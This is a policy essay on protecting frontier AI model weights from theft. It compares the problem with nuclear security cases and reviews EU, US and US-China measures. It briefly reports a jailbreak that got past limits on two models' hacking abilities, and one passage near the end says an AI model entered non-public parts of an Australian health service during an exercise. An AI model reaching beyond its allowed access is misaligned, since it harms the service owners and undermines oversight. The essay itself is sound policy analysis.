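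The break-up of the Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last three had the world's third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *With Courage and Persistence*. The US Nunn-Lugar programme paid for destroying missiles, bombers and submarines, moving warheads by train to safer storage, and improving security at the storage sites. It also supported civilian work for weapons scientists, so they had less reason to sell their skills.

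Litwak credits the programme with helping Russia deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and secure 24 weapons storage sites. American and Russian agencies also improved security at 42 other sites, which held more than half of the roughly 600 tons of weapons-usable material outside warheads. By November 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. Litwak puts it at $2 billion over two decades. But the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that annual spending grew from $400 million to more than $1 billion across three departments, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts about $4 billion by 2001. Litwak's figure probably covers only part of the work.

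These totals measure weapons destroyed and buildings improved because nobody can count prevented thefts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, has confirmed at least 20 thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium or plutonium worldwide, none in militarily significant quantities. This record is consistent with the programme having worked, though in 2014 an American government panel still found security weaknesses in Russia that a sophisticated conspiracy could exploit.

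The recipients were willing largely because they were poor. Their governments could barely pay the people guarding the weapons. Russia had also already promised to destroy many of its missiles under an arms control treaty, so American money covered work that Russia had to do anyway. Russia even profited from some of the work, diluting 500 tons of bomb-grade uranium and selling it to the United States as power station fuel under a 20-year agreement. Emptying its neighbours' arsenals also left Russia as the only nuclear power among the Soviet successor states.

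Ukraine bargained harder, and completed the transfer only after it obtained, in agreements in 1994, a promise of reactor fuel and assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and any state considering giving up something dangerous in return for promises will remember that.

Removing even a small amount of nuclear material could require paying for something else the recipient cared about. Anders Corr, in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011), puts the cost of removing 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one simple bomb, from a reactor site in Yugoslavia at about $7.5 million. Of that, $5 million went on cleaning up irradiated fuel that terrorists would have found hard to handle. Corr also notes that the United States would not improve security at operational Russian weapons sites,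 because Russia could use those sites to attack Americans. A government might be similarly reluctant to help a rival protect an AI model if it expects the rival to use the model against it.

In 2012, Russia announced it would not renew the programme. It could now afford more of its own security, and Litwak reports that it had come to resent being treated as an aid recipient. After two decades of joint work, the remaining cooperation still depended on wider relations between Russia and the United States, and it shrank further after Washington imposed sanctions over Ukraine in 2014. By early 2015, Russia had cancelled new security improvements in some of its closed nuclear cities.

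### Pakistan and the A. Q. Khan network

In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's uranium programme, worked in the Netherlands for the enrichment company Urenco and stole designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The leak helped Pakistan build a bomb, yet there is no public record of any state punishing the Netherlands for it. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

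Starting in the 1980s, Khan resold the technology to other countries. North Korea and Iran received enrichment technology, and Iran also got bomb-related drawings and a list of suppliers. Libya paid about $100 million for centrifuges and warhead drawings, but it lacked trained scientists and never unpacked much of the equipment.

American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated Khan's network, and they learned far more when Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003. Khan confessed on television two months later, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him. Musharraf assured President George W. Bush that no officials had taken part, but many experts on Pakistan doubted this. He promised to share what Khan told Pakistani interrogators but did not let American investigators question Khan.

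The Bush administration evidently decided not to punish Pakistan. Litwak explains that it wanted Pakistani help against al-Qaeda and information about what Khan had sold. In 2004 it named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes American weapons easier to buy. Treating the affair as one scientist's crime suited both governments, because deliberate sales by the Pakistani state would have been much harder to overlook than poor supervision. Leniency may have been a reasonable concession to get the network closed, and the State Department described it as defunct in 2013. But other governments could conclude that a useful ally would escape punishment for a very serious leak.

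Sanctions had a poor record in Pakistan. In 1990 the United States cut off aid over the bomb programme and withheld 28 fighter aircraft. Pakistan turned to Chinese missiles instead, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. President Clinton then imposed more sanctions, which President Bush waived after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States imposed these measures to stop Pakistan from having a bomb at all, which is a much larger demand than asking it to guard one properly.

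### Why Pakistan kept its helpers out

Weeks before the September 2001 attacks, two Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. The United States responded to the danger with a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The programme had cost almost $100 million by November 2007, when the *New York Times* revealed it. According to the Center for American Progress, an American research organisation, the help reportedly included helicopters, night-vision goggles, surveillance systems and fencing.

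Agence France-Presse, summarizing the story, reported that Pakistan took the equipment but refused to let American experts into its nuclear sites. Pakistan also would not reveal where its warheads were or exactly how it used what it had received. *Holes Emerge in Secret US Shield of Pakistan Nukes* (Quinn, 2007) quotes an American official as saying, "You are never sure what you really accomplished."

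Pakistani officials feared that anyone who knew where their country's nuclear weapons were could seize them. The fear grew in May 2011, when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without warning its government. Pakistan's leaders demanded a written guarantee that the United States would never send a similar mission to take the weapons.

Fear of a foreign raid can also make theft easier. Pakistan moves warheads by road to protect them from a surprise attack, which exposes them to any extremist who learns the routes from an insider. The possibility of an American raid therefore undermined the security that American money was supposed to provide. A developer that feared foreign sabotage might similarly spread copies of its weights across more sites, giving thieves more places to steal them from.

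The two governments also failed to agree on permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right codes. The Bush administration considered sharing the technology but decided that the law did not allow it, according to Business Standard (2007). The NZ Herald reported that some American officials worried Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. Pakistanis suspected that the locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". Pakistan later developed its own locks.

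The United States once tried to spread the idea of locks for nuclear weapons without handing over the devices. In December 1962, a Pentagon lawyer described the American system in a speech and urged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Soviet officials rebuffed early attempts to discuss the technology, preferring to rely on trusted guards, though they later fitted locks to many weapons. Publishing a method avoids the suspicion that comes with foreign equipment, because the recipient can build its own version. This approach would suit the task of securing AI model weights, except where the details would also help thieves.

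### What the law requires for nuclear material

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*, which binds every UN member. It requires states to account for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials, keep them secure during production, use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. It also requires border and export controls. All these measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council did not define either word.

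The resolution might cover some model weights. Its definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control list that someone could use to design or develop one of these weapons. If a government listed the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, it could argue that the resolution covered them. Other states might well reply that the Council did not have model weights in mind in 2004.

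Compliance depends mainly on states describing their own laws to a Security Council committee. The resolution called for first reports within six months. Two decades later, according to a United Nations account of a 2025 briefing, eight of the 193 member states had still not sent one, and only 48 had offered national action plans. The chair responded by writing to the states that had not reported and meeting with several of them, according to another United Nations document. In March 2026, the committee had only six of its nine experts in post, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

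The resolution contains no procedure for sending violations to the Security Council for punitive action, though Litwak writes that they would go there. The Council said only that it would monitor implementation closely and take further decisions if needed. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution does not authorise force. A state that wanted to punish poor security would have to persuade the Council to adopt a new measure, which any permanent member could veto.

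The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material has more precise rules. At first it dealt mainly with material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005, which took effect only in 2016, extends it to civilian material and facilities inside each country. Parties must pass laws on physical protection, appoint an authority to enforce them, and apply twelve principles so far as is "reasonable and practicable". The principles include matching protection to the current threat, giving the most dangerous material the strongest protection, and using several layers of defence in case one fails.

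If someone steals nuclear material, the convention also requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform other states that seem to be affected as soon as possible. This is the duty a foreign government would most want other states to have for model weights. But the convention does not apply to military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. Pakistan, for example, has joined the amended convention without having to open its weapons sites to anyone.

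Enforcement of the convention is weak too. Parties send their laws to the IAEA, and they met in 2022 to review the amended convention. The agency advises on security when a state invites it, but it cannot inspect guards and fences on its own initiative. One party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either has opted out. The convention sets no penalty for poor security. It helps a complaining state mainly by providing agreed principles to cite. AI treaty drafters have borrowed from nuclear law partly for this reason.

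### Threatening a negligent state

Some American strategists wanted stronger pressure than aid and reporting requirements could provide. Gallucci (2006), who had negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, proposed "expanded deterrence" in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*. He suggested threatening retaliation against states that might let terrorists obtain nuclear material, whether deliberately or by accident, because those states fear retaliation even if terrorists who want a nuclear catastrophe may not.

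Corr calls his version a negligence doctrine. If terrorists set off a bomb and the United States could trace the material to a state that had failed to secure it, the United States would retaliate against that state. He draws on an American legal rule that makes owners liable for entrusting a gun or car to someone they know is incompetent. The comparison is imperfect, because a state whose material is stolen has not entrusted it to the thief.

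The United States has come close to threatening retaliation against states that lose nuclear material through poor security, but it has not committed itself. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that he would hold the country "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state "supporting or enabling" terrorists who seek weapons of mass destruction. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, thought the new wording left room for retaliation after an accidental loss. The Obama administration kept the policy in 2010.

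Levi accepted threats against North Korea, whose leaders might deliberately sell a weapon, but argued that the United States should rule out retaliation against countries such as Russia and Pakistan for lax security. Their leaders already feared that domestic terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack on Moscow or Islamabad, so an American threat would give them little extra reason to guard their material. The threat would also lack credibility, since the United States would be very unlikely to bomb Russia over a theft, and economic penalties would be a much weaker threat. It would also discourage a state from letting in foreign experts, because what they learned could help trace material back to that state.

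His most important objection is that fear of punishment gives a state a reason to hide a theft. Other governments need to know in the first hours after a theft so that they can search for the material, but the state can hope to escape punishment only if nobody learns where the material came from.

Suppose terrorists have a 20 percent chance of carrying out an attack if the state keeps quiet, and a 10 percent chance if it reports the theft and other countries join the search. After an attack the state would suffer a punishment worth 100 units, provided others knew it was the source. Reporting makes that certain, so the expected punishment is 0.10 × 100 = 10. If investigators would have a 30 percent chance of identifying a silent state, silence has an expected punishment of 0.20 × 0.30 × 100 = 6, and the threat encourages silence. If they would have an 80 percent chance, the figure for silence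 rises to 16, and the threat encourages reporting. In general, a threat encourages reporting only when

chance of tracing a silent state > chance of attack after a report ÷ chance of attack after silence.

The dividing line in this example is 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but they fit Levi's exception for North Korea. He thought the United States could trace North Korean material fairly well, so North Korea's leaders had less to gain from hiding a loss. He judged the United States relatively poor at tracing material from Russia and Pakistan.

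Levi recommends a clear promise that no state will be punished for reporting a theft. He wants allies to make the same promise, since Russia might otherwise stay silent for fear of French punishment. But he opposes threatening even states that hide a theft, because outsiders would struggle to establish whether Pakistani officials, for example, had known about one, and the threat would still make Pakistan less willing to open its sites. The promise seems clearly right. His case against punishing concealment is weaker where there is good evidence that officials knew, such as their own messages about the loss.

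Other writers see more use in threats. Litwak quotes the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who argued that Pakistan would be unlikely to ignore another Khan if it expected others to trace his exports and punish it for an attack. Litwak himself defends the vagueness of the phrase "fully accountable", which may make a negligent state more careful without committing the United States to retaliate. But a state that has just lost material may keep quiet about it because a vague threat leaves it unsure whether it will be punished. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) also doubts that tracing can be relied on for deterrence, but supports investing in it to help governments respond after an attack.

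Levi wanted to penalize states for poor everyday security, before anything went missing. The United States could sell sensitive nuclear technology to Russia only if Russia met high security standards, or make military sales to Pakistan depend on progress in guarding its nuclear weapons. After a theft, all effort would go into recovering the material. For a government worried about the security of AI model weights, this is the most useful idea in the debate, because it allows pressure for better security without giving anyone a reason to hide a loss.

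### How far weights resemble fissile material

Operators can weigh and count fissile material. Their measurements have errors, and Levi doubted that anyone could ever fully account for North Korea's plutonium, but a count can still reveal that a container is missing. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector looking for a theft would have to examine access logs and outgoing data, which a skilled intruder may have altered. Taking inventory is therefore a much weaker safeguard for model weights than for uranium.

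Police can also recover stolen uranium, leaving the thieves with nothing, and a bomb uses up whatever they keep. Neither limit applies to weights, which can be copied and reused. Suppose that reporting a theft of weights lowered the chance of an attack only from 20 to 18 percent. By the same calculation as for uranium, a threat would encourage reporting only if investigators had more than a 90 percent chance of tracing an attack to a state that had stayed silent. Levi's objection would then be even stronger for AI. A prompt report could still help a great deal, for example by giving hospitals time to repair their software, and the more it helped, the lower that threshold would be.

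Stolen weights could be easier or harder to trace than uranium. Nuclear forensics compares a material's features with records of known stocks, which are incomplete because states keep details of their own material secret. If police seize a computer with stolen weights on it, they can compare the file with the developer's original number by number, and even a modified copy would probably show its origin. But after an attack, investigators may find only a malicious program or an engineered virus, and they might be unable to tell which model, if any, helped make it. For both uranium and weights, tracing the source does not show whether the state's leaders approved the transfer.

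Most of Nunn-Lugar's success came from eliminating weapons and nuclear material. Russia could sell diluted uranium, and many of the missiles were surplus. A frontier developer's weights are its main product, so a foreign government cannot expect to buy their destruction for a few million dollars. It could pay for better protection, but that would be closer to the US experience in Pakistan, where the owner kept the weapons and the donor could not check the results. A developer would have good reason to suspect a back door in foreign security equipment, and foreign experts who helped protect its network would learn how to break into it.

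Nuclear material and frontier AI models also differ in who owns them. Governments hold most weapons-usable nuclear material, so a foreign state can negotiate directly with the body that controls the guards. Most frontier models belong to private companies, and their home government may have to pass a law before it can require anything of them. But a company can accept a warning or technical recommendation without treating it as a surrender of sovereignty, and may do so faster than a ministry would.

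Khan's trade in nuclear designs resembles the theft of model weights more closely than the removal of Soviet warheads does. Nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of his drawings, and he had obtained the first ones from a company in a country that meant no harm. But Libya needed specialised equipment and trained people to use what it bought. Someone who steals a frontier model needs much less, and the model can supply some of the expertise that Libya lacked.

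## What do governments already demand of foreign AI developers?

Levi wanted to make nuclear and military sales depend on how well the buyer guarded its material, before anything went missing. Governments have begun to set similar conditions for AI. The European Union requires adequate security from anyone who sells a highly capable model in Europe, and the United States attaches security terms to exports of its most advanced chips. A company that refuses these terms can't sell its model in Europe or buy the chips. Withholding trade is usually retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act) at most, so neither government has had to accuse another state of breaking the law.

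The American measures mainly serve to keep American technology away from China. Only the European duty applies directly to how a foreign developer guards its own model.

### The European Union's security duty

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. An introductory passage of the Act lists theft and accidental leaks among the dangers, and mentions securing model weights as one way to guard against them.

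The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. 50,000 chips each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach that total in about six days, so frontier models are well above the threshold. Any company that places such a model on the EU market has the duty, wherever it is based, so OpenAI has the same obligation as Mistral, a French developer. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact.

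The Act does not define "adequate". A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission and which appeared in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that does not sign has to show this some other way. Signatories promise to:

- state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, in light of what their models can do
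- keep track of every device that holds unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- limit and log access to the weights, and screen the employees and contractors who have it
- have independent outsiders test the defences.

A March 2025 draft of the Code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version lets each company set its own security goal, which gives the Commission less to hold a company to, though it could still ask hard questions about that goal. Anthropic signed the Code, but its own standard excludes sophisticated insiders and the best-resourced non-state groups. This may fall short of its promise to set a security goal covering insiders and non-state attackers, though Anthropic could answer that its standard covers most of them.

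The Code exempts a model from the security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one, and the measures stop applying once a company publishes the model's weights. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. The exemptions also mean the EU demands more security from a company that keeps its weights secret than from one that publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

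The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code. It can also require a provider to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

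These powers partly solve the problem foreign governments have in finding out how well a developer guards its weights, because the Commission can ask the developer directly instead of relying on leaks or spies. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change the security duty in Article 55.

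The duty still depends on a sale. A developer that stays out of the European market has no duties under the Act, although thieves could still use its model against a European hospital. The Act also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. The Code calls for companies to protect a model throughout its life, including before release, but a company that kept a model purely for its own research could argue that the Act did not cover it. That gap matters because unreleased models have found weaknesses in encryption.

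American officials have objected to European technology rules in general more than to this duty. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. The American mission to the EU lobbied against the Code that spring. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it went beyond the Act, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

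Most frontier developers with large European sales are American, so the burden falls mainly on American companies, and an American official might suspect protectionism. The security duty seems to give little ground for that suspicion. The French developer Mistral has to comply too, the companies would want most of the measures for their own protection, and none requires them to stop development.

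### Security conditions on American chips

The Biden administration tried to make chip sales depend on the security of model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule sorted the world into 18 close allies, a group of arms-embargoed countries including China and Russia, and everyone else. To qualify to buy chips in bulk, a data-centre operator outside the allied group had to protect its buildings, vet its staff, and secure its networks to roughly the level that the American government requires of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data.

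The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for trusted destinations. Published weights were exempt. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on American chips, so a developer in the middle group might have needed an American licence to export its own model's weights.

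The weight control never operated. In May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The rule is evidence that a government once thought such conditions workable, but it doesn't show whether foreign companies would have met them.

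The Trump administration has since negotiated similar conditions country by country. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Both had to accept strict security and reporting requirements. The department published few details, so outsiders cannot compare the terms with RAND's levels.

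G42 and Humain develop models as well as run data centres, so these agreements are the closest the United States has come to demanding that a foreign AI developer improve its security. The security terms also help protect the weights of any American models run on Gulf servers. G42 and Humain agreed because they badly wanted the chips. A government worried about the security of OpenAI or Anthropic could not easily do the same, because few countries control anything those companies need as much.

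The latest American rule deals with companies that use restricted chips without importing them. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American-owned buyers. It says the department cited diversion risk in those five countries, meaning the chance that a controlled item reaches a prohibited user or use.

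BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that issues export controls, says the remote-access test is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries (BIS 2026). The test depends on who a data centre's customers are, regardless of how well it guards the models on its servers. A Malaysian data centre may need a licence if it has many Chinese customers, but passes the test if it has none.

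The rule could still make some stolen models less useful. A Chinese company that had copied an American model would find it harder to rent enough foreign chips to serve it to millions of people. But third countries have most reason to fear theft by criminal gangs, and a gang that ran the model on a few rented servers would probably not use a "significant" amount of computing power.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

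The American government has intervened much more abruptly against one of its own developers. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered customers abroad, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

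The trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Someone had shown that users could bypass the limits on the models' hacking abilities. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, reports that officials also worried about "military intelligence users in China, Russia, or other countries of concern". Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

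The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but this order applied to all foreigners, a scope Just Security called unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

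It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the customer receives only answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In earlier guidance, the Commerce Department had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not in itself an export. Theft would be closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, because the weights would leave the country, but thieves would ignore a licence requirement.

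The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let selected partners and their foreign employees use the models, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

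Anthropic added filters that blocked more hacking requests and sent some routine programming work to an older model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also promised the government access to models before their release. Accounts conflict on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the government kept restricting it to approved American users, but Lutnick's statement, quoted by Fox Business, ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, so access may have looked restricted even without a legal control.

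Some people suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out again. Anthropic said other companies' models had the same weakness. If so, it is hard to explain why the order applied only to Anthropic. But Sobhan reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The government also lifted the order once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, as one would expect if safeguards were the real concern. The government seems most likely to have had mixed motives, but outsiders could not test its account because the order and the evidence for it were secret.

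The episode has limited value as a precedent for pressure between states. The United States was regulating a company under its own jurisdiction, and it objected to what users could make the models do. The dispute did not involve theft of weights, and the published terms of release set no particular level of weight security. The order also named only two models. The America First Policy Institute points out that Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept using a more capable unreleased successor, and that a foreign adversary could steal such a model before the government knew of it.

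But the order shows that a government can treat a frontier model as a controlled item with a diversion risk and restrict it immediately because of a demonstrated weakness. Another state could use the same reasoning to bar a foreign model from its own market until the developer improved its security. It would have more trouble imposing the same remedy, because only the home state could order Anthropic to cut off customers elsewhere.

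Foreign customers complained instead that they had lost a service overnight because of a decision in which their governments had no part. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". A European government that asks Washington to supervise American developers more strictly may be asking for more such cutoffs.

### Distillation and China's reply

In September 2026, American agencies made their most detailed accusation yet about the taking of AI capabilities, and directed it at the alleged takers. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The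 companies allegedly hid behind resellers and middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions.

The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of output from Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of the data the company took. They conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

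The advisory treats the American developers as victims, though it does ask them to defend themselves better. It recommends that they:

- watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less
- share information with one another and with cloud companies.

The advisory's recommendations carry no penalty. The advisory has little to do with the security of model weights, because the main harm the agencies describe is to America's technological lead, and the misconduct includes breaking the companies' terms of use.

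If the United States took the same attitude to a theft of weights, it would blame the thief and treat the developer as a victim. This would suit the US government if Chinese spies robbed OpenAI. It would help much less if a gang robbed OpenAI and used the weights to attack a hospital in Brazil, because the Brazilian government would want to know why the weights were so easy to steal. A government can blame the thief and still ask the owner to take more care, as the agencies accepted when they recommended better defences.

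The claim that Beijing probably knew could matter legally, because a state's knowledge is central to due diligence. But the United States has said it sees no settled general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, and "probably" falls well short of the standard of proof the judges applied in the Corfu Channel case. It is also doubtful that breaking a company's terms of use harms another state in the way the duty covers.

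China rejected the accusation without discussing the evidence. On 9 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and to open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. An American complaint about weak security at a Chinese developer might well get the same answer, especially if the evidence were secret.

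### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have come closer to addressing theft in talks about shared risks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point that restarted the two governments' talks on AI risk. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

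Such a protocol would directly address the theft of weights by criminals or terrorists. It would also have to cover open-weight models, which non-state actors can download. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open and advise the United States not to use the talks to press for restrictions. Bessent's aim would therefore make sense mainly for each side's closed models. In May, China confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

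Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested using the dialogue to agree on red lines, including one on model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to expect at first. They recommended regular exchanges between technical experts on testing and safeguards, with neither side making its actions depend on the other's. That is a realistic start for governments that distrust each other, but experts could exchange good practice for years without either government promising to warn the other of a theft.

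When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

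Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the meeting there was still no public definition of an incident, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

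The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not produce a public definition of "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest result was an agreement, described by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent also said that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

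The theft of a model's weights could count as an incident under the public wording. Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models, and the loss of a dangerous model to a criminal group easily fits that description. His remark in May about non-state actors also supports this reading. But the US government could read the phrase as covering only a model that behaves dangerously, such as one that breaks into a foreign network during a test. A theft would then be an ordinary crime until someone used the stolen model.

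Whether a government would report a theft probably depends on whom it suspects. If a gang stole a model from an American company and was likely to attack targets in both countries, Washington would have a good reason to call Beijing, which might be able to find the gang's servers or protect Chinese hospitals. If Washington suspected Chinese intelligence, a call would amount to an accusation and would reveal what American investigators knew. In the first days after a break-in, investigators may not know who did it, and waiting would be the safest choice for an official, even though a gang could make many copies of the model in that time.

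Fear of punishment would also discourage reports, as Levi argued about stolen uranium. The two governments could adopt his remedy and promise not to punish each other for losses that are reported promptly. They could also specify that a report is required once a developer has good evidence that someone has copied the weights of a dangerous closed model, even if nobody knows who did it.

The EU's Code of Practice shows that such a definition is easy to write. Signatories commit to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of a model's weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it. That is slow if thieves can use a model the same day, but a signatory that loses its weights cannot claim it was never asked to report the loss.

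A channel between the United States and China leaves out other countries. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. Australia needed to know, but it would not have found out through a US-China channel. After a theft, Brazil or Indonesia would be in the same position unless it had its own arrangement with the developer's home state.

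## What would proposed international agreements require?

A treaty could promise countries such as Brazil and Indonesia a warning if a model is stolen, which a private channel between Washington and Beijing would not give them. Researchers have proposed several AI treaties, but most aim to control the training of powerful models and deal only briefly with protecting finished ones. One of the most detailed drafts would allow states to bomb a data centre to stop forbidden training, but would not require any state to secure data centres against theft.

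### Existing models under the MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

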